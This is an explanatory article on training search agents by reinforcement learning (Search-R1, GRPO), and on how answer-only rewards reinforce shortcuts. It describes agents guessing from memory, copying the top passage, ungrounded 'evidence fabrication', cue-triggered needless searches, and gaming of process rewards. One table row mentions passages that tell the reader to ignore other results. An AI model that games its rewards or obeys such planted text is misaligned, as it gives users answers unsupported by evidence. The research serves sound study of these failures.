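# Rewarding retrieval quality to keep search agents from relying on spurious features of documents

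## How a retrieval agent is trained by reinforcement learning

A retrieval agent is a language model that answers questions by searching a document collection. It reasons in writing, sends a query to a search engine, reads the passages that come back, and repeats these steps until it gives an answer. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*, distinguish this from ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, where a system typically retrieves once and answers once. An agent determines whether to search, what to search for and when to stop.

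Developers can train a retrieval agent by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many questions, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. The simplest version uses an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer. Developers don't have to write example searches for the model to copy. But the reward for an answer is the same whether the agent found the evidence, drew on parametric memory (information stored in the model during training), or relied on a spurious feature of the retrieved text. A spurious feature is a property that correlates with right answers in training but does not make them right, such as a passage's position at the top of the search results.

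Researchers have proposed adding retrieval-quality rewards to the basic training recipe to discourage answers that don't rely on the evidence. These rewards score what a search returned or how the agent used it. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of the recipe without them.

### One question through the loop

Search-R1 starts from an existing language model (Qwen2.5, in sizes from 3 to 14 billion parameters). A short instruction tells the model to reason between one pair of text markers, put any search query between a second pair, and put its final answer between a third. When the model finishes a query, the software pauses the model, searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia with the query, adds the top three passages to the text, and lets the model continue. If the model produces neither a usable query nor an answer, the software inserts a line telling it to rethink.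 The attempt ends when the model gives an answer or has taken four actions. The complete record of reasoning, queries, passages and answer is called a trajectory.

Jin and colleagues trace how the agent answered a question asking for the birthplace, city and state, of the singer behind a women's fragrance named "Curious". The agent first searched for information on the fragrance and retrieved a passage identifying the singer as Britney Spears. It then searched for her birthplace and retrieved a passage giving it as McComb, Mississippi. After one more search, for the location of McComb, it correctly answered "McComb, Mississippi". A comparison model, trained by reinforcement learning on the same questions but without a search engine, relied on its parametric memory. It wrote that the singer was Beyoncé and incorrectly answered "Houston".

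Just before the third search, the agent wrote that it still needed to find out which city and state this was, although the passage it had been given named both. Jin and colleagues interpret the search as the agent verifying its own conclusion, which may give it too much credit.

### Scoring the answer

Search-R1's reward is exact match: 1 if the final answer is the same string as the reference answer, 0 if it is not. There is no bonus for searching or for keeping to the format. The other common answer score is token F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. *SQuAD* (2016), an earlier reading-comprehension benchmark, has the standard definitions of both. Punctuation and articles do not count, and where a question has several accepted answers the best match does. For F1, let P be the share of the predicted answer's tokens (roughly, words) that occur in the reference, and R the share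 of the reference's tokens that occur in the prediction. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If the agent had answered only "McComb", precision would be 1 and recall would be 1/2, for an F1 of 0.67. Exact match would be 0.

Both scores compare strings, so they can reject a correct answer or reward one that the retrieved passages don't support. Asked for the title of Weezer's debut album, the agent retrieved a passage describing the self-titled album "often referred to as" The Blue Album, and answered "Weezer". The reference answer was "The Blue Album", so the reward was 0. Jin and colleagues class this as a failure and blame poor decomposition and irrelevant passages, but the passage was the right one and the answer was the album's formal title. In another case, the agent correctly said which of two baseball executives was older, but its reasoning gave a precise birth date for one of them,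 Jed Hoyer, that doesn't appear in the printed passages. Those passages are cut short, so the date may have come from the missing text or equally from parametric memory, and exact match is 1 in both cases.

### From a score to an update

A trajectory contains both text the model generated and passages retrieved from Wikipedia. Training raises or lowers the probability that the model assigns to each token, which makes sense only for tokens the model chose. If the retrieved tokens were included, a right answer would also train the model to reproduce the retrieved passages, and a wrong answer would train it to avoid their wording. Jin and colleagues therefore mask the retrieved tokens, leaving them out of the training loss. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this raised average exact match over seven question sets from 0.343 to 0.431. The gain for the 3-billion-parameter model was smaller, from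 0.262 to 0.303, and masking slightly lowered its score on two of the seven sets.

Masking keeps the model from being trained to imitate the retrieved passages, but what it writes next still depends on them. Training can therefore reinforce either a sound way of reading a passage or a reliance on its incidental features.

The next step turns rewards into updates. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, samples several trajectories for the same question and compares them. Each trajectory's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

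$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The sign of the advantage determines whether training makes the trajectory more or less likely, and its size determines how strongly. Search-R1's GRPO runs use groups of five trajectories. Suppose five attempts at the fragrance question went as follows.

| Invented trajectory | Final answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
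|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the singer, then her birthplace | McComb, Mississippi | 1 | +0.6 | +1.095 |
| Same two searches, then a needless third | McComb, Mississippi | 1 | +0.6 | +1.095 |
| Same two searches, but leaves out the state | McComb | 0 | −0.4 | −0.730 |
| No search, recalls the wrong singer | Houston | 0 | −0.4 | −0.730 |
| Four fruitless searches | none | 0 | −0.4 | −0.730 |

The mean reward is 0.4. The squared deviations add up to 1.2, and dividing by four, as in the sample formula, gives a variance of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.548. Dividing the deviations, 0.6 and −0.4, by 0.548 gives the advantages in the last column. (Software that divides by five instead gets +1.225 and −0.816, with the same pattern.) The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that an advantage is purely relative to the other attempts at the same prompt. If all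 five answers are right, or all five wrong, every deviation is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes that implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation, which keeps the division defined in that case.

With an outcome reward, every token that the model wrote in a trajectory receives that trajectory's advantage. In the second row, the tokens of the needless third query receive +1.095, the same as those of the query that found the birthplace. The agent in the third row searched as well as the one in the first, but all its queries receive −0.730 because its answer lacked a state. Deciding which steps deserve credit or blame is called the credit assignment problem. Plain GRPO relies on averaging over thousands of questions, where good searches should appear more often in trajectories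 with right answers and so be reinforced. Any other habit that tends to precede a right answer is reinforced in the same way, even if it is unsound.

The update itself is cautious. For each token, the algorithm takes the ratio ρ of its probability under the updated model to its probability under the model that produced the trajectory, and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big).$$

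Search-R1 sets ε to 0.2, so the objective stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved about 20% in the favoured direction. A further penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. The objective also averages over the tokens the model wrote, so a single token contributes less in a long trajectory than in a short one, though its advantage is the same. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm and Search-R1's default, replaces the group comparison with a second trained model that estimates the expected reward at each point in the text. PPO was the more stable of the two algorithms in Jin and colleagues' runs.

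This limited signal is enough to teach an agent to search. During the first hundred or so training steps, Search-R1's responses got shorter as the model dropped filler. Afterwards, it searched more often and its reward rose. *ReSearch* (2025) reports another agent that learned the same kind of loop through GRPO, with no worked examples of reasoning to imitate. But what an agent learns depends on what the search engine returns. In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), an agent trained with a search engine that returned random noise learned to avoid searching altogether. In the original Search-R1 experiments, three passages per search worked better than one or five (average exact match of 0.431, against 0.375 and 0.400). The suggested explanation is that one passage often misses the evidence, while five bring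 in irrelevant text that may teach the model to discount what it retrieves.

### Rewarding the steps

A process reward scores an intermediate step, such as one search or one piece of reasoning. *DeepSeekMath* includes a form of GRPO that uses process rewards. It normalises the step scores across the group, then gives each token an advantage equal to the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. If a trajectory has three steps with normalised scores of +1, +0.5 and −1, tokens in the first step get an advantage of +0.5, those in the second −0.5 and those in the third −1. Step scores make credit assignment finer, but a step that scored well can still get a negative advantage because of later steps, as the second step does here.

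Retrieval-quality rewards are process rewards for searching. An agent earns a relevance reward for retrieving passages that bear on the question or contain needed evidence, and other versions depend on whether it used what it found. A consistency reward is a related process reward that the agent earns when a step follows from the evidence and reasoning before it. The scores may come from human annotations or from a judge model, a language model that grades another model's steps. An agent may game any such score by raising its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

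### The question sets

Most experiments on these agents use the same few collections of questions. *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) contains real Google queries, for each of which annotators marked a paragraph and a short answer on a single Wikipedia page. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) contains 95,000 questions written by trivia enthusiasts, with supporting documents that were found separately. PopQA, from *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), contains questions made from entries in the Wikidata database. A single fact is usually enough to answer a question in any of the three.

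Other sets are multi-hop, meaning that a question either needs the answer to one step before the next or compares facts from different pages. HotpotQA, by Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), has about 113,000 questions that crowd workers wrote, each while looking at two Wikipedia paragraphs. These paragraphs are the question's gold passages, the ones annotated as containing the needed evidence. The workers also marked the supporting sentences. One version of the test adds eight distractors, passages that look relevant but do not support the answer. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, by Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), introduced 2WikiMultiHopQA, which was built from templates and Wikidata. Its 192,606 questions have two gold passages each, or four when the question compares two things that the agent must first identify. *OptiSet* (2026) describes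 Bamboogle as 125 hand-written two-step questions, chosen partly because a direct web search often fails on them.

Gold passages make it possible to measure evidence coverage, the share of a question's annotated evidence that the agent has retrieved. An agent that finds one of the two gold paragraphs for a HotpotQA question has a coverage of 0.5.

Questions that seem to require several facts can sometimes be answered with fewer. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) discusses a HotpotQA question about the satirical novel for which the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* is best known. The model is meant to identify the author, Kurt Vonnegut, and then find his novel. But only one person in the supplied passages is best known for a satirical novel, so a model can pick out the title without knowing who wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect*. This is a shortcut, a way of reaching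 rewarded answers without using the evidence the question calls for. By the paper's arithmetic, a model that gets each step right with probability p completes k linked steps with probability of at most p^k, which is 0.41 for p = 0.8 and four steps. If the model can guess the last step half the time without the first three, it gets more reward on average by skipping them.

To prevent this, Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue by chaining single-fact questions and discarding chains in which a trained model could answer a later step without seeing the earlier answer. One remaining question is what currency is used where Billy Giles died, and the answers to its three steps are Belfast, Northern Ireland and the pound sterling. *ConRAG* (2026) reports 1,252 answerable validation questions with two steps, 760 with three and 405 with four, and each step has its own supporting paragraph. *Compositional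 Self-Improvement* (2026) still uses the dataset and scores answers by exact match.

Jin and colleagues trained Search-R1 on Natural Questions and HotpotQA together and tested it on all seven datasets. The table compares exact match for their 7-billion-parameter base model with that of the same model trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine.

| Question set | Linked facts needed | With search | Without search |
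|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | usually one | 0.480 | 0.297 |
| TriviaQA | mostly one | 0.638 | 0.539 |
| PopQA | one | 0.457 | 0.202 |
| HotpotQA | two, sometimes only one | 0.433 | 0.242 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | two to four | 0.382 | 0.273 |
| MuSiQue | two to four | 0.196 | 0.083 |
| Bamboogle | two | 0.432 | 0.296 |

On TriviaQA, the model without search scored more than four fifths as high as the search agent, so a right answer there is weak evidence that an agent used its passages. Just over half of the questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA are comparisons, typically between two named things or with a yes-or-no answer, so a blind guess at one of these is right about half the time. The training data also include easy questions. Yang and colleagues classed 18,089 HotpotQA questions as mostly answerable from one paragraph but kept them in the training set, where they make up a fifth of the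 total.

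## Why rewarding only the answer reinforces shortcuts

How strongly an outcome reward reinforces a behavior depends on how often the agent does it and how much better the agent scores when it does. Training can therefore favor a shortcut over careful reading as long as the shortcut gets more answers right.

### How a habit gains from reward

Take a single yes-or-no choice, such as whether the agent copies its answer from the top search result without reading further. It does this with probability p. Let y be 1 in attempts where it copies and 0 in the others. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a family of training rules called REINFORCE, from which GRPO's update descends. After an attempt with reward r, the rule changes the parameter that controls p in proportion to

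$$(r-b)(y-p),$$

where b is a baseline, such as the group's mean reward.

Let m₁ be the mean reward when the agent copies and m₀ the mean reward when it doesn't. Copying attempts make up a share p of the total, and for them y − p is 1 − p. The others make up a share 1 − p, and for them y − p is −p. The average change is therefore

$$p(1-p)(m_1-b)-(1-p)\,p\,(m_0-b)=p(1-p)(m_1-m_0).$$

The baseline cancels out. This leaves the covariance between the behaviour and the reward, as Chung (2023) notes in *Structural Credit Assignment with Coordinated Exploration*. If the agent scores better when it copies, it will copy more. The factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability of copying, is largest when the agent copies half the time and shrinks towards zero as it copies almost never or almost always. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the size of the update from a given question but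 not its direction.

The formula doesn't account for why m₁ and m₀ differ, and in a small sample the difference may be luck. Chung imagines a town of 99 people who choose a mayor by flipping coins and later judge their own votes by how the economy did. One person's vote changes the result only if the other 98 split evenly, which happens about 8% of the time. Otherwise, that person is learning from noise. The needless third search in the earlier example gains credit in the same way.

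More data removes this kind of error. Over enough questions, a search that has no effect on the answer should gain nothing. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the way these methods assign credit as "post hoc ergo propter hoc" (after it, therefore because of it), but adds that the estimates are unbiased. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) likewise says that the methods converge on the best policy in the limit, although this can take a long time.

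A shortcut is a harder problem because it really does earn a higher score. If copying from the top passage gives the reference answer for most training questions, training on more questions of the same kind will strengthen the habit more reliably. Taking the shortcut then maximizes the reward, even though the agent has no good reason to believe its answers.

### Why the shortcut gains first

Suppose naming the main entity of the first passage gives the right answer 60% of the time. Careful reading gives the right answer only 40% of the time at first, because the agent writes poor queries and misreads passages. With practice, it could reach 85%. The table shows the average pressure towards the shortcut, p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀), for three values of p.

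| Accuracy of careful reading | Shortcut's lead | Shortcut used 50% of the time | Used 90% | Used 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | +0.20 | +0.050 | +0.018 | +0.002 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | −0.25 | −0.063 | −0.023 | −0.002 |

Training favours the shortcut until careful reading becomes right 60% of the time, and works against it after that. But the agent practises careful reading only in attempts where it doesn't take the shortcut, so the shortcut can persist long after the agent could have learned something better. If the agent already takes the shortcut 99% of the time, only about one in twenty groups of five attempts will contain a careful one. Even if careful reading were then right 85% of the time, training would push the agent back towards it only about a twentieth as strongly as it first pushed the agent away.

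The agent can also keep using the shortcut on some questions once careful reading earns more reward on average. Suppose it learns to recognise the 60% of questions on which the shortcut works. On those questions the shortcut is always right, while careful reading is right at most 85% of the time, so the outcome reward still favours the shortcut by at least 0.15.

*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in mathematics, where a model can reach a right answer by guessing or skipping steps. A judge model found flawed reasoning behind 20% to 40% of the right answers from three language models. When one of these models was trained with an outcome reward, its accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share of its right answers stayed near 30%. Scoring flawed right answers as wrong slowed the early gains but later produced better results on a competition test, as one would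 expect if shortcuts help at first and hinder learning later. The exact shares are uncertain because many of the judge models tested tended to count trivial faults, such as an unsimplified fraction, as errors.

A search agent in *MEM1* (2025) may have learned a shortcut. Around step 150 of training, its valid searches began to fall sharply while its reward kept rising. The paper attributes this to a shortcut, perhaps searching less to avoid formatting errors. But an agent that had learned to search more efficiently would show the same pattern.

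The early lead in the worked example also depends on the shortcut being easy to learn. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found in experiments with planted cues that shortcuts formed only after an agent had learned to use the relevant tool reliably.

### Equal credit for evidence and guesswork

The same problem appears within a single GRPO group. Suppose the second of the five invented attempts at the fragrance question had instead reached its answer by a shortcut.

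| Invented trajectory | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the singer, then reads her birthplace in a passage | McComb, Mississippi | 1 | +1.095 |
| Copies the first place name in the top passage, without checking what it refers to | McComb, Mississippi | 1 | +1.095 |
| Finds the singer and her birthplace, but leaves out the state | McComb | 0 | −0.730 |
| No search, recalls the wrong singer | Houston | 0 | −0.730 |
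| Four fruitless searches | none | 0 | −0.730 |

The rewards are the same as before, so the advantages are too. The attempt that read the birthplace and the one that copied a place name both get +1.095. The third attempt also relied on evidence but got a lower advantage, so the two evidence-based attempts average only about +0.18, less than the shortcut gets within this group. Training may also reinforce the shortcut more strongly per token, because shortcuts usually produce shorter trajectories.

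Parametric memory can hide a bad search in the same way. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *RAG-Gym*, note that a poorly worded query can still lead to a right answer if the model fills the gap with what it already knows. The query is then rewarded even though it didn't support the answer. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes another strategy, in which a model guesses the answer first and then writes a plausible justification for it. If only the outcome is rewarded, a correct guess earns the same reward as real reasoning and takes less effort.

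In *SOAR*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that wrong answers are uninformative too, since the reward is the same whether the agent misremembered a fact or misread a passage. They used a judge model to check whether agents' reasoning depended on facts in the retrieved text, and it marked 16.0% of Search-R1's cases as ungrounded, compared with 13.4% and 11.1% for two other search agents. They call this "evidence fabrication" and describe it as leading to incorrect answers, but they instructed the judge to ignore whether the answer was correct. The 16.0% can therefore include lucky right answers, which an outcome reward reinforces, as well as wrong ones, which it discourages. The figure also comes from an agent that was already trained, so it doesn't show that the outcome reward caused the ungrounded reasoning.

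### Training on questions without evidence

Stronger evidence comes from training questions that the agent had no proper way to answer. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared Search-R1's copy of Wikipedia, which many later agents also use, with the annotated evidence for HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. The copy was missing 295,331 supporting documents. It lacked the gold passages for more than a third (3,321) of the 9,000 training questions they had drawn from the three datasets.

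Such questions can change the model even if the agent can't find the evidence. The model learns from a group of eight attempts only when some are right and others are wrong. When Zhao and colleagues trained an agent with Search-R1's outcome reward, it answered 1,697 of the 3,321 questions correctly at least once. It answered 831 of those correctly in every attempt, so they gave no training signal. The other 866, almost a tenth of the training set, had both right and wrong answers and therefore changed the model. Three other training methods produced between 698 and 890 such mixed groups.

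A lucky guess can have a large effect in these groups because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies rare successes. If one attempt in eight is right, its advantage is about +2.5, more than twice that of the right answers in the group of five.

Zhao and colleagues say that the signal from the 866 groups may largely reflect guesses from parametric memory. They seem right to be cautious, because the agent could have found real evidence if another Wikipedia page contained the same fact as a missing gold passage. It could also have guessed blindly on the two-way comparisons in 2WikiMultiHopQA.

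To measure how much the missing documents had hurt training, Zhao and colleagues added them to the corpus and trained the agents again. Agents trained on the repaired corpus scored 2 to 6 points higher (out of 100) than agents trained on the original when both were tested on the repaired corpus, and 0 to about 4 points higher when both were tested on the original.

The repair could have helped both by ending the reward for guessing on the 3,321 questions and by turning those questions into useful practice. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained agents without them. The gap between the two corpora shrank to about one point or less, which confirms that the missing documents had caused it. The results for the agent trained with the plain outcome reward, all from tests on the repaired corpus, give some idea of how much each effect contributed.

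| Training questions | Training corpus | Average exact match |
|---|---|---|
| All 9,000 | original | 43.7 |
| Only the 5,679 with evidence in the original corpus | either one | about 46 |
| All 9,000 | repaired | 49.5 |

Removing the unanswerable questions, which made up over a third of the training set, raised the score by more than two points, so they were probably hurting training. Putting them back with their evidence added roughly another 3.5 points. This division of the total gain is approximate, since doubling the batch size alone changed this agent's score by nearly two points. But all four training methods did better without the unanswerable questions, so the improvement from removing them is less likely to be due to chance.

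An agent could avoid guessing by declining to answer, but exact match gives it no reason to. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, work out what would. Suppose a right answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ. An agent whose answer has probability q of being right can expect to earn q − (1 − q)λ by answering, so it should answer only if

$$q>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With λ = 1, answering has a higher expected reward than declining only if the agent is more likely to be right than wrong. Exact match corresponds to λ = 0, so any guess with a chance of being right is better than declining. Yang and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on questions whose key passage they had deleted from the corpus, with a prompt that allowed it to decline. Before training, it declined 47% of the time. After 100 steps or fewer of Search-R1's training recipe, which rewards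 exact match, it declined between 3% and 14% of the time in three runs.

### Making the shortcut fail in training

The covariance formula also supports a more optimistic view, since an outcome reward punishes any shortcut that does worse than the alternative. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, develop this argument for GRPO. Let s be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning leads to a right answer, β the same chance for unsound reasoning, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, the expected advantages are

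$$\frac{(1-s)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for sound reasoning and }\ \frac{-s(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for unsound reasoning.}$$

If α is greater than β, training makes sound reasoning more common without rewarding it directly. Wen and colleagues also tested this in mathematics, using a judge model to check the reasoning as well as the answer. After training with an outcome reward, a 32-billion-parameter model was more likely than before to produce at least one fully correct solution, given anywhere from one to 1,024 attempts.

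This is compatible with Ding and colleagues' finding that the flawed share of right answers hardly changed. Suppose the outcome reward raises accuracy from 30% to 60% while three in ten right answers remain flawed. Sound right answers then double from 21% to 42% of all attempts, and flawed ones double from 9% to 18%.

The argument depends on α being greater than β. Wen and colleagues assume that it is, arguing that pretraining gives models a strong sense of logic. This is plausible in mathematics, where an arbitrary guess is rarely right. It is less safe for search questions, because many have yes-or-no answers or answers the model already remembers. In the worked example above, α starts at 0.4 and β at 0.6, so the same algebra favours the shortcut.

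Developers can try to reverse that inequality by removing training questions that the model can answer without searching. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe for language models, discards every question that the model can answer in any of eight attempts without tools. This removed about a quarter of the set. Further filtering by difficulty left about 2,200 of the initial 36,614 questions, so the approach can discard most of the data.

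*Dr. Free* (2026) instead trains a model to write questions that resist shortcuts. It scores how likely the right answer is when a model has all the evidence, then subtracts the highest score under any of several shortcut conditions, such as having no passages. Suppose the right answer scores −0.2 with all the evidence, −2.0 with no passages and −0.3 with only the last passage. The difference is 0.1, because the last passage alone is nearly enough to answer the question. This works only for shortcuts that the developers thought to include.

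Another remedy is a complete corpus, which is the one Zhao and colleagues' results support most directly. *REDSearcher* (2026) trains its agent on a local collection of tens of millions of documents, including the pages its developers retrieved while constructing the questions. The evidence is therefore always available, along with plenty of irrelevant text. But a complete corpus doesn't prevent shortcuts that work even when the evidence is available, such as naming the main entity of the first passage.

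To discourage a shortcut, the training data have to include cases where it fails. More questions of the same kind may not be enough. When Zhao and colleagues compared training sets of 9,000, 15,000 and 45,000 questions at about the same total compute, the larger sets made training steadier but didn't improve the best scores. EchoSpec varies the corpus instead. For a given question, one version contains many paraphrases of a false answer, another repeats the true answer in the same wording, and a third lacks the key passage, so the agent should decline to answer. An agent that trusts whatever the corpus repeats will fail on some of these versions.

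EchoSpec isn't a pure test of varied data, however. Its reward gives full credit for an answer only if the agent retrieved the key passage, and it adds a bonus for retrieving that passage even when the answer is wrong. These are retrieval-quality rewards, and they act on a different part of the problem. Varied data change how often each behaviour leads to a right answer, while a retrieval-quality reward changes what the agent earns besides the answer. If the bonus is w, and the agent earns it in a share e₁ of shortcut attempts and e₀ of careful ones, the shortcut's lead becomes

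$$(m_1-m_0)+w(e_1-e_0).$$

In the worked example, the shortcut starts with a lead of 0.2. If careful attempts earn the bonus 80% of the time and shortcut attempts earn it 40% of the time, any w above 0.5 reverses that lead. But if the agent retrieves the same passages either way and just reads them carelessly when it takes the shortcut, e₁ equals e₀ and a retrieval bonus makes no difference.

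## Which accidental features models come to rely on

In the worked examples so far, the shortcut relied on a passage being at the top of the search results. A model could also rely on many other features. The table sorts them, using the question about the singer behind the fragrance "Curious", who was born in McComb, Mississippi.

| Feature | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Cue in the question | The question carries a tag that looks like a web source, so the agent searches |
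| Format and style | The agent answers correctly from plain text but not from the same passage in HTML |
| Position | The agent trusts a passage because it is the first result |
| Overlap with the question | A passage about another singer's perfume repeats most of the question's words |
| Stray answer string | A passage about railways happens to mention McComb, Mississippi |
| Misleading or instruction-like content | A passage states that the singer was born in Houston, or tells the reader to ignore the other results |

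The last row is a borderline case because a false statement is more than an accidental feature of a text. But a model that believes the statement because it is detailed or confidently worded is relying on accidental features.

Researchers can show fairly easily that a model is sensitive to one of these features by changing only that feature and asking again. To show that reinforcement learning caused the sensitivity, they also have to compare the model before and after training. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang and colleagues made both comparisons for cues in the question.

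### Cues planted in the question

One experiment used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions, with access to web search and a Python interpreter. Half the questions came from Natural Questions, where searching helps, and half from DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems where running code helps. Each training run added one cue to every factual question and none to the mathematics questions. The cue was a made-up web-index tag, a tag reading "REFERENCE", or an instruction to put the final answer between two markers. None of these cues affects whether a question requires a search.

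After 30 training steps, the agent was tested with and without the cue on mathematics questions from DeepMath and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The last column gives results for agents that were also penalized for needless tool calls.

| Cue in training | Test | Search rate with cue | Search rate without cue | With cue, after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index tag | DeepMath | 22.6% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
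| Web-index tag | GSM8K | 40.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| "REFERENCE" tag | DeepMath | 9.5% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| "REFERENCE" tag | GSM8K | 21.3% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Answer-marker instruction | DeepMath | 23.4% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Answer-marker instruction | GSM8K | 9.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The largest rise in search rate was 39.2 percentage points, for the web-index tag on GSM8K. The same cues changed the search rate by less than half a point in the untrained model and by less than two points in a model trained without cues. The habit of searching when a cue appears therefore came from training with the cue. No mathematics question in training had a cue, so the agent never earned a reward for searching on a mathematics question with one. It earned rewards for searching on other questions that had the cue, and the habit carried over to questions where searching was useless.

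Needless searching can go undetected in an outcome score. With the web-index tag, the agent searched needlessly on GSM8K at a rate of 40%, but its accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%. With the answer-marker instruction, the agent searched less, but its accuracy fell much further, from 93.4% to 81.6%. The instruction probably interfered with the agent's answers in some other way as well.

The habit also depended on how reliably the cue went with searching in training. Yang and colleagues varied the share of training questions with the answer-marker instruction that called for a search. At 100%, the instruction raised searching on DeepMath by 21.7 points. At 90% and 80%, it raised searching by about 12 points, and at 70% or below, by between 0 and about 2. Adding training questions that have the cue but don't call for a search may therefore be enough to stop a shortcut from forming, though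 nobody knows whether the threshold would be the same for other cues or longer training.

Yang and colleagues then tried the reverse arrangement. They attached code-like cues, such as the header of a programming notebook, to the mathematics questions and checked whether the agent ran Python needlessly on factual ones. The effect was small. The largest rise in Python use on Natural Questions was 5.2 points, and the same cue produced a rise of 3.4 points in the untrained model and 4.1 in a model trained without cues. The agent's accuracy on DeepMath also stayed between 45% and 50% during training, while its accuracy on Natural Questions rose from about 45% to 75%. By the covariance argument, training does little to increase the use of a tool that doesn't raise the reward, so there was no growing use of Python for the cue to become associated with.

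To test whether code-like cues were simply weaker, Yang and colleagues also put each kind of cue on the other kind of question. Search-like cues on mathematics questions produced no needless use of Python. Code-like cues on factual questions raised needless searching by at most 3.5 points, even though the agent had learned to search well. A strong shortcut seems to have required both a tool the agent could use and a cue that looked related to that tool. The evidence that the agent must be able to use the tool is limited, because it compares only one tool the agent learned to use with one it didn't, and each run used a single random seed.

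### The penalty for needless calls

To remove the habit, Yang and colleagues added a process reward for the decision to use a tool. A judge model reads the question and the tool call, and marks the call as needless if a competent model could answer without it. Each needless call subtracts 0.5 from the reward, so a correct answer after two needless searches receives no reward. Agents trained with this penalty almost never searched on mathematics questions, with or without the cue. With the cue present, they answered about 92% of GSM8K questions correctly.

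An agent that had stopped searching altogether would produce the same numbers. Yang and colleagues don't report how often the penalised agents searched on factual questions, or how many of those questions the agents answered correctly, so their experiment doesn't rule out that the agents had stopped searching.

A competent model acting as judge may know things that a small agent doesn't, so it may mark searches as needless when the agent needs them. On Natural Questions, search raised Search-R1's exact match by 0.183. If one search per question accounts for that gain, each search adds 0.183 to the expected reward. The expected penalty per search is 0.5 times the share of searches that the judge marks as needless. Once that share passes about 37%, the agent gets more reward by not searching, even on questions it can't answer from memory.

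### Format and style of a passage

In *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) changed how retrieved passages looked while keeping their meaning. In one example, they asked a model for the atomic number of indium, which the retrieved passage listed as 49. The model answered 49 when the passage was in JSON and 59 when the same text was in Markdown or YAML.

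They call any such property a spurious feature, whether or not it went with right answers in training. Their taxonomy has five kinds, divided into 13 variants:

- **Style:** simpler or more complex wording.
- **Source:** a paraphrase by another language model or by the model under test.
- **Logic:** sentences in reverse order, in random order, or in an order chosen by a language model.
- **Format:** JSON, HTML, YAML or Markdown.
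- **Metadata:** a timestamp, or a web address that points to Wikipedia or Twitter.

Yang, Wu and colleagues started with 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and retrieved 100 Wikipedia passages for each. Mistral-7B, one of the two models in the main test, could answer half of the questions from parametric memory. A 70-billion-parameter model rewrote the passages to produce the style and source variants, and simple rules produced most of the others. The researchers then used a language model to check whether each original and its variant implied each other, and discarded pairs that failed in either direction. They also discarded variants that had lost the reference answer's wording.

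The robustness rate measures how sensitive the model is to a variant. It is the share of original and variant pairs where the model was right with both or wrong with both. The table shows one variant of each kind for Mistral-7B, on questions it could answer from memory and passages that contained the answer.

| Change to the passage | Right answers lost | Right answers gained | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
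|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler wording | 7.3% | 7.7% | 73.0% | 73.4% |
| Paraphrase by another model | 5.9% | 6.5% | 71.8% | 72.4% |
| Sentences reversed | 5.4% | 5.2% | 69.9% | 69.7% |
| HTML | 9.3% | 3.7% | 70.8% | 65.2% |
| Timestamp before the model's knowledge cutoff | 2.6% | 2.5% | 65.0% | 64.9% |

Simpler wording changed whether the answer was right in 15% of pairs, but average accuracy hardly moved because the gains and losses cancelled out. HTML did more lasting harm, but some changes helped. Markdown raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, the other model, from 63.9% to 67.0%. Robustness rates were similar whether or not the models could answer the question from memory.

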